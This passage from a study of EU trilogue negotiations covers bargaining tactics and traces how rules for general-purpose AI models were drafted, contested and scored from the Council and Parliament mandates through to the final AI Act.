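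Parliament's negotiators find this tactic harder to use. The rapporteur can't check what the absent governments would accept, but the shadow rapporteurs sit at the table and often nod in agreement. Egendal points out that this helps Parliament respond quickly but makes it harder for the rapporteur to claim credibly that Parliament can't move.

A narrow majority doesn't seem to help either. Ripoll Servent and Panning argue that such a majority makes it easier for the Council to play Parliament's groups off against each other. In Egendal's interviews, one ambassador described visiting one political group after another with the commissioner during breaks, starting with the group that had a problem. A diplomat described using breaks in technical meetings to find out from assistants which groups were most reluctant. If the Council learns that four of Parliament's five negotiating groups would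 accept tests by manufacturers' own staff, it has little reason to satisfy the fifth.

The Council's negotiators can sometimes concede more than they say they can. On one file, according to a member of Parliament, the ambassador couldn't reach colleagues at four in the morning and agreed to more than the mandate allowed. He planned to tell the other governments later that morning that they could either accept the deal as it stood or reject it.

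### The last trilogue

When negotiators think they can finish, they schedule an "open-ended" trilogue, meaning they intend to stay until they have a deal. Most lines are green (agreed) by then, and one Commission official said staff try to leave fewer than ten points open. Some of these are the hardest disputes, and others are points negotiators have deliberately left open to trade.

Trading works because Parliament and the Council often care about different things. Suppose that winning on outside testing is worth 6 points to Parliament and 3 to the Council, and the reverse is true for the range of products covered. If they split the difference on both, each side gets 4.5 points. If Parliament wins on testing and the Council on the range of products, each gets 6. Parliament then has a strict testing clause that covers fewer products. If it had cared more about the range of products, it would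 have traded the testing clause away.

Egendal watched negotiators put together a package like this at almost two in the morning. The Presidency conceded one article in return for the Council's version of another, and offered to split the difference on a threshold, an approach its representative admitted was not very scientific. The last dispute was over a single sentence, and Parliament accepted the Council's original wording after one rapporteur joked that a Commission lawyer wanted to go to bed. On another file, an ambassador who had been unyielding in the main room went through Parliament's draft during a break and accepted one point after another. In return, he said, the Council expected its own version of one further point and would not negotiate about it.

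Rapporteurs make similar trades inside Parliament. One adviser said that a rapporteur might promise a group its first two priorities if it gives up the third. Parliament puts some amendments in its mandate mainly to trade them away, and one assistant described adding demands that Parliament's side knew would not survive. Nearly half of the interviewees mentioned trading.

Neither Kirpsza nor König and colleagues found that trading helps Parliament. Trading could still be as common as the interviews suggest if it mostly affects which amendments survive rather than how many.

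Time pressure can help Parliament. A Presidency lasts only six months, and its officials want to finish laws in that time. A member of a commissioner's staff remembered an ambassador who fought hard over a point nobody else understood, then suddenly gave way because bigger fights were waiting. This fits Kirpsza's finding that Parliament does slightly better when the Presidency is busier, though the Presidency's declared priorities made no difference.

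Rapporteurs are in a hurry too, because if they leave without a deal, settled points may reopen and the next Presidency may be less cooperative. Another interviewee saw Parliament lose a point in the early hours because its negotiator was exhausted. A phrase like "where appropriate" is easy to accept at the end of a long meeting, and the longest trilogue that Egendal knows of, the last one on the AI Act, took 38 hours over three days.

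### The Commission's drafting

The Commission has no vote on the result, but its officials often write the compromise text, and they aren't neutral. One commissioner's aide described trying to find wording that would satisfy both sides but stay closer to the Commission's original proposal. The Commission's negotiators also have instructions. Before a final trilogue, they write a note on the open points and the options they could accept, and the commissioners approve it, sometimes only the day before.

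On one file, according to an assistant on Parliament's side, the rapporteur and the ambassador agreed on a point in a small room, but the Commission's written version looked completely different. The Commission defended its version in the main room, and the Council backed it. The ambassador gave Parliament's team five minutes to decide. The team came back with a fallback text it had prepared earlier and told the Council to take it or leave it, and the Council took it. The Commission's officials might say they were only fixing a legal problem, but without the fallback, Parliament would probably have had to choose between the Commission's wording and no deal.

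Egendal observed a similar intervention. A rapporteur asked for a break to check whether the shadow rapporteurs could accept an offer, but before the break began, the Commission's representative announced strong reservations and said that the Commission had no mandate to agree. The negotiators dropped the break and sent the point back to their staff. In principle, Parliament and the Council could have gone ahead without the Commission. Their reluctance to do so may be one reason why the Commission's support predicts an amendment's success so well.

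How hard the Commission defends a proposal may depend on disputes among its own departments. Laloux and Panning studied this in *Why Defend Something I Don't Agree with?* (2021), using text mining to measure how much proposals change. Ripoll Servent and Tacea, in *Resilient Institutions* (2021), summarise the study as showing that anticipating conflicts is important to a commissioner's success. An amendment's chances may therefore depend partly on whether the commissioner anticipated conflict over that part of the text.

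Some negotiators prefer to leave the Commission out. One assistant met the Presidency without it to discuss a single topic and found it easier to explain Parliament's position. The commissioner has nothing to do during some breaks, and one diplomat remembered a commissioner who waited for about eight hours.

### After the deal

When the negotiators reach a deal, parts of the law may not have been written yet. Staff then hold further technical meetings to write the missing text. Egendal found that they still negotiate over substance at this stage, as well as translating the law and tidying its legal language. After the deal on the EU's Nature Restoration Law on 9 November 2023, staff met on 10, 13 and 14 November. On the AI Act, they met again in January 2024, a month after the deal.

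In the late-night trilogue that Egendal watched, the rapporteur proposed leaving one open issue for staff to clarify. Someone sitting next to him whispered that the negotiators should "add some constructive ambiguity" and close the deal. Vague wording helps to end the meeting, but it leaves a decision for later. If negotiators agree that "independent bodies" will test dangerous products, for example, staff might have to decide whether a manufacturer's own subsidiary counts as independent. Parliament's staff can object, but by then the politicians have announced the deal and won't want to reopen it.

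### Lobbying a closed negotiation

Companies and campaign groups can't attend trilogues, and the documents they can request may leave out the most important offers. An official of a Parliament committee said that negotiators never put their positions in the fourth column of the trilogue table, because the public can request the document under freedom of information rules. The judgment in *De Capitani* may therefore give outsiders access to the table but not to the proposals that negotiators are discussing.

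People who know the negotiators can learn much more. Lobbyists came up in 18 of the 62 interviews, and Parliament's side often made the first contact. One assistant described meeting companies and non-governmental organisations soon after reading the Commission's proposal, and another phoned someone at an interest group to ask for ideas. During one long negotiation, an assistant's team checked the content of the talks with outside organisations. One adviser shares draft compromises with trusted lobbyists.

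These contacts include business and civil society, but they favour organisations with staff in Brussels who can comment on a draft within hours. Large companies probably meet those conditions more often than small campaign groups. This is an inference from how the contacts work, because Egendal didn't measure whose wording survived. The European Ombudsman and Transparency International, a campaign group, have criticised the secrecy of trilogues, and technical meetings are even harder for outsiders to follow. A group that wants outside testing can read every amendment while Parliament's committees are working on the text, but once the trilogues begin, it needs someone inside to tell it about changes such as the addition of "where appropriate" to the clause.

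## How rules for general-purpose AI entered the drafts of the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended use. The proposal banned a few uses, set strict requirements for a list of "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, and put almost no duties on most other systems. A general-purpose model can write essays, translate and answer questions, so it has no single intended use, and the proposal had no rules for it.

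Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it, and a recruitment firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the proposal, the recruitment firm would be the "provider", the company legally responsible for the finished system. It would have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data and document how the system works. The developer, which chose the data and trained the model, would have to help only as far as their contract required.

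### The Council's drafts

Slovenia held the Council Presidency in the second half of 2021 and circulated a first partial redraft on 29 November, after 18 governments had sent written comments. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) added an Article 52a, which said that selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not by itself make anyone subject to the Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a European think tank note, quotes the accompanying recital. The recital covered systems able to perform functions such as speech recognition, translation and question answering, and treated them as having no "intended purpose" under the Act. The recruitment firm would still have all the duties, and the developer's exemption would now be explicit.

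France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and replaced this article on 13 May. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) states that the aim was to divide responsibility more fairly between the companies that make general-purpose systems and those that build high-risk systems with them. If a general-purpose system might serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, its developer would have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for users, and accuracy and cybersecurity. The developer would also check its own compliance, monitor the system after release, keep the documentation for ten years and give companies like the recruitment firm the information they needed.

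The French draft left out the requirements on record-keeping, human oversight and quality management. It also exempted small and medium-sized companies. Any developer could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, in its instructions. The developer had to do this in good faith, and the exclusion would not count if the developer had enough reason to think that people might misuse the system.

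The Czech Presidency kept these articles in its draft of 23 September 2022, the *Third Presidency compromise text* (Council of the EU, 2022), but the requirements would no longer apply directly. The Commission would first have to carry out a detailed impact assessment and then specify how they applied to general-purpose systems in an implementing act, a Commission rule on how to apply a law uniformly. A committee of national officials would vote on the draft act. Parliament could not veto it, although it can veto delegated acts.

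Ministers adopted this approach as the Council's mandate on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) gave the Commission 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt the implementing acts. On paper the requirements were broader than in the French draft, because the article referred to the whole chapter on high-risk systems instead of only parts of it. But until the Commission acted, developers would have had to do little beyond cooperating with companies that built on their systems. If the Commission missed the deadline, the main requirements would not have applied at all. The Council's explanation was that member states would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied.

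The general approach also limited which harms a developer had to consider. It tied risk management to possible high-risk uses, which came from a list of areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. Helping a user write malware is not on that list, so a developer probably would not have had to test for it.

The German digital industry association Bitkom (2022) also objected to the postponement, arguing that the duties of general-purpose AI developers were too important for the EU's administration to decide instead of its legislators.

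### Which committees had a say in Parliament

In Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees jointly led work on the Act, with Benifei and Tudorache as rapporteurs. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2023) lists three associated committees and their rapporteurs: industry (Eva Maydell), culture and education (Marcel Kolaja) and legal affairs (Axel Voss). The environment and transport committees gave ordinary opinions.

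The Council's summary of Parliament's work mentions only that the associated committees had "shared and/or exclusive competences". Parliament's draft voting list for the joint committee vote in May 2023 marks nine industry committee amendments to Article 15, on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, as adopted without a vote under Rule 57. Members' rival versions of the same passages would then fall. The industry committee therefore had exclusive competence over that article. The last entries for Article 14, on human oversight, also have no vote, probably because the legal affairs committee controlled that article.

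These two articles applied to high-risk systems. Parliament's duties for general-purpose models ended up in Articles 16 to 29a, which cover the responsibilities of providers and other companies in the supply chain. The legal affairs committee's amendments there had no special protection and would lapse if the lead committees adopted their own compromise.

### Where Article 28b came from

The rapporteurs published their draft report in April 2022. According to Open Future, it had no amendments on general-purpose AI.

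Five months later, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) proposed a recital that would class a system as general-purpose if it needed further training after its release, and treat that training as adapting it to a specific purpose. Another recital would keep open-source systems outside the Act until someone put them into service, and then make that person responsible instead of the developer. Neither recital required developers to test anything.

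The rapporteurs' compromise amendments dropped both recitals. Compromise amendment 3, which covered Articles 16 to 29a, replaced more than 200 tabled amendments, including the recital on general-purpose systems and dozens of amendments from the rapporteurs' own draft report. Another compromise amendment replaced the recital on open source.

The voting list shows where each tabled amendment would have gone in the law, and none of those listed for these articles would have added an Article 28b. The duties for foundation models, Parliament's term for general-purpose models, must therefore have entered the formal text through the rapporteurs' compromise amendment 3, not through an associated committee's opinion.

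Some of the ideas may still have come from tabled amendments. Compromise amendment 3 also replaced proposals for new articles elsewhere in the Act, including an Article 3a from a group of liberal members, an Article 4b from Benifei and other social democrats, and an Article 23a from the legal affairs committee. The list does not give the wording of these proposals, so some may have covered general-purpose AI. That would help explain why the rapporteurs addressed them in a compromise on the supply chain.

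Besides using their committees' opinions, Voss and Maydell tabled amendments with another member, Deirdre Clune. In six entries between Articles 16 and 29, the list pairs one of these with an identical amendment from the legal affairs committee. All twelve would fall if compromise amendment 3 were adopted.

*Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, had made a different proposal only weeks earlier, in March 2023. They wanted to classify AI systems that produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". The compromise instead created separate duties for foundation models, without classing them as high-risk.

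The two committees adopted the report on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. On 14 June the plenary adopted the amendments that became Parliament's mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. These amendments included a safety provision that was missing from the draft report.

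### What Article 28b required

Parliament defined a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data at large scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Article 28b (amendment 399 in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) applied before such a model went on the market, whether the developer sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence.

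| Duty | What the developer had to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Show that it had identified, reduced and mitigated reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not mitigate | Independent experts were only one suggested method |
| Data governance | Use only datasets that it had checked for suitable sources and possible bias | The measures only had to be "appropriate" |
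| Testing | Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and test extensively during development | No minimum level for any of them |
| Energy use | Apply standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste, and make consumption measurable | No duty until the standards existed |
| Documentation | Write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions for companies that build on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years | None stated |
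| Quality management | Set up a system to ensure and document compliance | Developers could experiment with how to do this |
| Registration | Enter the model in an EU database | None stated |

The strongest safety provisions in Parliament's text required risk assessment and testing. Unlike the Council's version, they covered a model's risks whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk system. A developer would have had to consider whether its model could help with a cyberattack, if that risk to safety was reasonably foreseeable.

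Article 28b required "appropriate methods such as" model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts. The words "such as" would have let a developer argue that its own staff's tests were also appropriate, and no regulator or laboratory had to approve the model before release.

Some terms in Article 28b were also vague. It did not define corrigibility, which in AI safety research usually means that people can correct an AI system or shut it down without the system resisting. The article required developers to take account of the state of the art, including benchmarks that the EU would help to develop. The practical meaning of corrigibility would have depended largely on standards and guidance that did not exist yet.

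Developers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to meet the Act's transparency rules, so that people would know when they were dealing with AI. They had to train their models with adequate safeguards against producing illegal content and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

A separate amendment to Article 28 covered companies that built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system. It required the model's developer to give them the technical documentation, access and other help they needed to comply.

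Corporate Europe Observatory cites a Stanford University study that found developers largely did not meet the requirements Parliament proposed. Many scored especially badly on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

According to a Council of the EU note comparing the two mandates, Parliament's put requirements directly in the law, while the Council's left the Commission to adjust them.

| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
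|---|---|---|
| What the duties apply to | General-purpose AI systems that might have high-risk uses | Foundation models, whatever their use |
| When the content is settled | In a later Commission act | In the Act itself, apart from standards and guidance |
| Who assesses the risks | The developer | The developer, possibly with independent experts |
| Small and medium-sized companies | Exempt | No exemption in Article 28b |
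| Excluding high-risk uses | Removes the duties if done in good faith | Makes no difference |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not on the list of duties | Not in Article 28b |

Neither the Council's nor the Parliament's mandate set stricter duties for the most powerful models. The Council's definition of general-purpose AI included simple speech-recognition systems, and the Parliament's Article 28b did not distinguish between a small company's foundation model and one that cost hundreds of millions of euros to train.

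### What influenced the drafts

ChatGPT did not shape the Council's text, because ambassadors had unanimously approved the final version on 18 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Ministers adopted the general approach six days after the release, a timing that Corporate Europe Observatory notes. The French Presidency had written duties for general-purpose AI in May, and the Czech Presidency had postponed them in September. The next Czech draft, which the Council of the EU (2022) discussed in October and November, made only small changes, such as an instruction for the Commission to consider the special features of the AI supply chain. Open Future reported that the general-purpose rules ministers adopted were the same as in September.

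ChatGPT may have had more effect on Parliament. Members had debated general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but the rapporteurs' plan to regulate text generators and Article 28b both came after ChatGPT's launch. This timing supports Corporate Europe Observatory's view that ChatGPT intensified the debate, but it doesn't show whether Parliament would have adopted similar duties without ChatGPT.

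Companies lobbied heavily while Parliament was writing its mandate. Corporate Europe Observatory used members' registered meetings to count 277 about AI in 2023, up to 12 October, including 225 before the June vote. Two-thirds of the 277 were with companies or trade associations, up from 56 per cent in 2019–2022, and about a tenth were with civil society groups. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

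These figures are probably too low, because they leave out meetings that members did not register or whose descriptions did not mention AI. They also measure only who got access, not what anyone said or whether it changed the text. There is less evidence of what companies asked for. Minutes of a March 2023 meeting between Microsoft and the Commission, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained under freedom of information rules, record that Microsoft wanted regulation to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament who met the companies, recalled that OpenAI asked for "flexibility" and that Microsoft's ethics team preferred voluntary commitments.

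Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked, because Parliament dropped the idea of treating general-purpose systems as high-risk soon after the peak in March. The timing fits, but the rapporteurs may also have needed the votes of Voss's group, the centre-right European People's Party, which was the largest in Parliament. The compromise went against Microsoft's main request, since Article 28b regulated the technology itself. Lobbying may have helped to remove the high-risk label without stopping the new duties.

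The group's claim about the Council has a similar weakness. It links the Council's decision to let the Commission set the requirements later with an intense campaign by large technology companies, which wanted the duties to fall on the companies that use their systems. The postponement did suit developers in the short run. But Bitkom objected, so at least part of the industry disliked having the Commission decide, and the Council said that governments wanted control over the details.

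Civil society groups were dissatisfied with Article 28b. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights organisations, said that it covered general-purpose systems only "to a limited extent" and was much narrower than Parliament's earlier work on them.

The influence of groups concerned with AI safety is harder to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a report in which The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, warned that the most advanced models were opaque and that developers were racing to build systems they themselves call dangerous. However, Corporate Europe Observatory does not connect that report to any clause. "Interpretability" and "corrigibility" are terms from AI safety research, so somebody involved in the drafting probably knew that work, but the voting list does not show who suggested the terms.

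Companies' reactions to the finished mandate are better documented. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, and later withdrew the threat. In position papers sent to governments, Google argued that the rules should apply only to the most capable foundation models when companies deploy them for high-risk uses. Microsoft preferred Parliament's "more targeted approach" to the Council's, but wanted to delete the references to independent experts. The US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Companies and governments probably would not have tried to change this wording if they had thought that "such as" made it harmless.

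Meta sent governments a 134-page table modelled on the trilogue's four-column document, with its own wording in the fourth column.

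## Which of Parliament's general-purpose AI rules survived

Negotiators opened the trilogues on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, the day the plenary adopted Parliament's mandate, and met again on 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a Presidency note to the ambassadors, these four meetings settled some of the less controversial parts of the law but only explored compromises on general-purpose AI. Negotiators therefore did most of the bargaining over Article 28b in the six weeks before the fifth and last trilogue, on 6–8 December. Parliament secured binding rules for general-purpose AI models, but none of Article 28b's safety provisions still applied to every model.

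### Six weeks of bargaining

On 24 October, negotiators came close to agreeing on a tiered approach, in which the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful models. According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023), Parliament thereby gave up its plan for rules covering all foundation models. It made this concession, at least in outline, before the governments' revolt in November.

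On 5 November, Spain, which held the Council Presidency, circulated a draft that would have required every developer to document what its model could and couldn't do, and to show that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks and meet auditing requirements. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the law itself.

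The talks broke down on 9 November. France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change to pressure from national AI companies. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha feared that the rules would put them further behind American and Chinese competitors. The three governments instead proposed a code of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. Together they represent well over 35 per cent of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the law.

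On 19 November, the Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers but replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All developers would describe how their models work in short documents called model cards. Developers of models that posed a systemic risk would have additional monitoring duties. The Commission proposed to measure this risk at first by computing power. Developers could follow codes of practice to show that they complied. The negotiators discussed this text on 21 November, and it became the new basis for the talks.

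Parliament and the Council were still deadlocked on 27 November. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament would accept a code if the law also contained basic duties for all developers. It also wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. The Presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

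The next day, however, the Presidency sent the ambassadors a draft that did go further. Its duties were binding, though the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) described them as "very limited". The ambassadors gave the Presidency a revised mandate in two meetings, on 29 November and 1 December. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), France was still arguing for "regulated self-regulation" at the second meeting, while other governments were somewhat more flexible.

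The last trilogue began on 6 December with a 22-hour session, mostly on general-purpose AI and who would enforce the rules. By 7 December the negotiators had provisionally agreed on both. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* described the agreement as close to the Commission's compromise, with codes that would complement the rules instead of replacing them. The negotiators then turned to police use of facial recognition and other law enforcement questions, and announced a deal late on 8 December.

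### The Council's second thoughts

The ambassadors still had to approve the deal, and in January 2024 several governments tried to change it. *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* (Mangin) reports that Paris and Berlin were said to want to revisit the rules on general-purpose AI. Some governments also wanted to reduce the role of the AI Office, the new Commission body that would supervise developers. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) reports that some countries even discussed going back to the trilogue. Italy and Austria also had doubts, and together with France and Germany they could have blocked the law.

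Germany's government agreed to support the deal on 30 January, after the FDP, a liberal coalition party, dropped its objections. France followed. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, the text changed little at the last minute, but France obtained regular updates to the systemic-risk threshold and a recital on business secrecy. Member states' ambassadors approved the deal unanimously on 2 February. They also gave the Commission several additional tasks, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). Parliament voted for the law on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

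### What became of each duty

Articles 51 to 56 of the final law, Regulation 2024/1689, cover general-purpose AI models. Article 53 sets duties for all of them, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations) to train it. A developer can try to show that a model above this threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

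The table divides Article 28b into 14 duties and matches each with the text that the Council of the EU published for adoption in 2024. The scores use the same weights as the large count of amendments, with 0.5 for partial acceptance and 0.75 for unclear cases. The first five duties are safety provisions.

| Duty in Article 28b | Counterpart in the final law | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks, and document those that remain | Art. 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | Systemic-risk tier only | 0.5 |
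| Evaluate the model and test it extensively | Art. 55(1)(a): evaluate it, including with adversarial testing | Systemic-risk tier only | 0.5 |
| Reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity | Art. 55(1)(d): protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Systemic-risk tier only | 0.5 |
| Reach appropriate levels of predictability, interpretability and corrigibility | None | Dropped | 0 |
| Train generative models with safeguards against illegal content | None | Dropped | 0 |
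| Use only datasets checked for suitable sources and bias | Annex XI: describe the data and any such checks | Weakened | 0.5 |
| Reduce energy use, resource use and waste | None | Dropped | 0 |
| Make energy consumption measurable | Annex XI: document known or estimated consumption | Weakened | 0.5 |
| Write technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model | Art. 53(1)(a) and (b), Annexes XI and XII, with an exemption for many open-source models | Kept for all models | 0.75 |
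| Keep the documentation for ten years | Art. 54(3)(b): applies through the EU representatives of foreign developers | Weakened | 0.5 |
| Set up a quality management system | None | Dropped | 0 |
| Register the model in an EU database | Art. 52: notify the Commission, which publishes a list | Systemic-risk tier only | 0.5 |
| Follow the transparency rules for generative AI | Art. 50: applies to providers of AI systems | Weakened | 0.5 |
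| Publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Art. 53(1)(d): publish a summary of all training content | Kept for all models | 1 |

Some of these results are easy to dispute. The November draft replaced registration with notification and a public list. The table counts the list as a weaker form of registration, but a stricter reader could say registration was dropped. The documentation duty scores 0.75 because Article 28b explicitly covered open-source models, while the final law exempts those outside the systemic-risk tier from the duty. The transparency rules now apply to whoever provides a finished system, such as a chatbot, so a developer that only sells access to its model no longer has to follow them.

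Parliament's data rule would have prohibited developers from training on datasets that they had not checked. Annex XI instead requires them to describe their data and, "where applicable", the methods they used to detect bias. No rule requires developers to make checks, though one that made none would have little to describe.

A developer below the systemic-risk threshold must document its testing process and evaluation results, but no article requires it to run any particular test. Developers in the systemic-risk tier must run adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Parliament's Article 28b did not mention these tests by name, so the final law is more specific on this point.

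The change from "reasonably foreseeable" to "systemic" risks also narrowed the duty for the companies that still have it. Under Article 28b, any developer that could foresee its model giving dangerous advice about mixing medicines would have had to reduce that risk. The final law imposes the duty only in the systemic-risk tier, and only for risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. Dangerous medical advice might not qualify, because much weaker models can give it too.

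Independent experts have no row in the table because Article 28b mentioned them only as an example of a suitable method. Articles 51 to 56 mention them only among the groups that may help write the codes of practice. Annex XI requires developers in the systemic-risk tier to describe any "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, which leaves the choice to them. They must also describe any work on "alignment". This documentation requirement is the closest the articles and annexes on these models come to the ideas behind "corrigibility".

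### What neither mandate contained

The most distinctive parts of the final rules were in neither co-legislator's original mandate.

| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | None | None, but the AI Office would define a "large training run" | 10²⁵ operations |
| Systemic-risk tier | None | None, though generative models had extra duties | Articles 51, 52 and 55 |
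| Codes of practice as a way to show compliance | None, only general voluntary codes of conduct | None, only general voluntary codes of conduct | Article 56 |
| Developers of models report serious incidents | No | No | Article 55(1)(c), systemic-risk tier only |

Parliament came closest to a compute threshold in amendment 529, which lists the AI Office's tasks. In the version on EUR-Lex, the office would publish guidelines on how much training counts as a "large training run", record known cases and report on them every year. It would also discuss "industry best practices for self-governance" with developers. None of these tasks would have imposed a duty on developers of large models, so they aren't early versions of Articles 55 and 56, but they show that someone in Parliament was already thinking about compute.

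Genna suggests that the Commission borrowed the stricter tier from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which has additional rules for very large ones. A threshold was easier to set there, because regulators can count a platform's users and revenue. Genna finds the AI Act's definition of systemic risk somewhat circular, since it depends on "high-impact capabilities", which are whatever the most advanced models can do.

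An acceptance rate misses all of this. Incident reporting is a safety provision by any reasonable definition, but the rate doesn't count it as a success for Parliament's negotiators because Parliament had not asked for it in its mandate. Laloux and Delreux found that trilogues add only about 4 per cent of a law's words on average, but in this chapter the negotiators added the structure that determines who has to do what.

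### The last ten days

The Presidency's draft of 28 November makes it possible to see what changed at the very end.

| | Presidency draft, 28 November | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| At least 10,000 business users in the EU | Enough to put a model in the systemic-risk tier | One of several criteria for the Commission to consider |
| Model evaluation | All models | Systemic-risk tier only, with adversarial testing added |
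| Energy consumption | Not in the text | All developers document it, except for exempt open-source models |
| Marking AI-generated content | Developers of models | Providers of AI systems |
| Open-source models | No exemption, but a question to the ambassadors about one | Exempt from some duties if outside the systemic-risk tier |
| Updating the threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts, which Parliament can veto |

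Parliament gained a lower threshold, though its negotiators had wanted it lower still. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is in the systemic-risk tier under the final law but would have been outside it under the Council's revised mandate. The Presidency had asked the ambassadors only whether the codes for systemic-risk models could cover energy measurement. Agence Europe's report of the provisional agreement also limited energy reporting to the higher-risk models, so the negotiators or their staff must have extended it to other models afterwards. The switch to delegated acts is harder to attribute to bargaining, because the Presidency told the ambassadors that implementing acts were not legally possible for this purpose.

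Model evaluation is the exception. Article 28b required it for all foundation models, and the Presidency's draft required it for all general-purpose models, but the final law requires it only for those with systemic risk. The ambassadors may have removed the wider duty when they revised the mandate, or the negotiators may have dropped it in the trilogue. Parliament's side had already asked on 27 November for binding evaluation and testing rules for systemic-risk models in particular, so it may not have fought to keep them for other models. Comparing only the two original mandates with the final law would not show that the wider duty nearly survived.

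### What the score depends on

The 14 duties add up to 5.75 points, or 41 per cent for Parliament. This is close to the 44 per cent in the large count, but the similarity means little because the 41 per cent depends on how one divides the article into duties.

Article 28b has 11 numbered or lettered items that contain duties. Counting each item as one unit, which groups testing, cybersecurity and corrigibility together, gives a score of 5.25 out of 11, or 48 per cent. Counting by formal amendment gives 0.5 out of 1, because the whole article is amendment 399. None of the three ways of counting is wrong, but they give different scores for the same text.

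The five safety duties score 30 per cent, against 47 per cent for the other nine. These scores still hide the main feature of the deal, which is that some duties survive only for developers in the systemic-risk tier. Such a duty scores 0.5, although each developer has either all of it or none. The table below therefore scores the two kinds of developer separately, counting a duty limited to the tier in full for developers inside it and as zero for everyone else. Notification still scores 0.5 inside the tier because it is weaker than the registration it replaces. Documentation counts in full there because the open-source exemption doesn't apply.

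| | All 14 duties | 5 safety duties | 9 other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole law | 41% | 30% | 47% |
| Developers in the systemic-risk tier | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| All other developers | 27% | 0% | 42% |

Only the last row shows what happened to the safety provisions. Above the threshold, Parliament got three of its five safety duties (60 per cent), plus incident reporting, which it had not asked for. Below the threshold, it got none of the five. With so few duties, judging one differently changes the safety figures a lot. The 60 per cent is somewhat generous because the final Act covers systemic risk, which is narrower than the foreseeable risk in Parliament's text. The zero is more secure, since it would change only if describing tests counted as testing.

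The five-point scale adapted from Burns leads to a similar conclusion. Article 28b's testing duty would score 4, because it was binding but allowed developers to check their own work. The Council's 2022 mandate would score 3, because its requirements had no clear content until the Commission acted. The final law would score 4 for models in the systemic-risk tier, but it has no testing duty to score for other models.

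### Why these duties and not others

Commission support was the best general predictor of success in the studies of amendments, and it fits this case fairly well. The deal ended close to the Commission's November compromise, and the four duties that disappeared were already missing from the Presidency's later draft of 28 November. But the Commission probably considered what France and Germany could accept when it wrote its compromise, so its support may partly reflect the Council's views. The Commission had also left general-purpose AI models out of its 2021 proposal.

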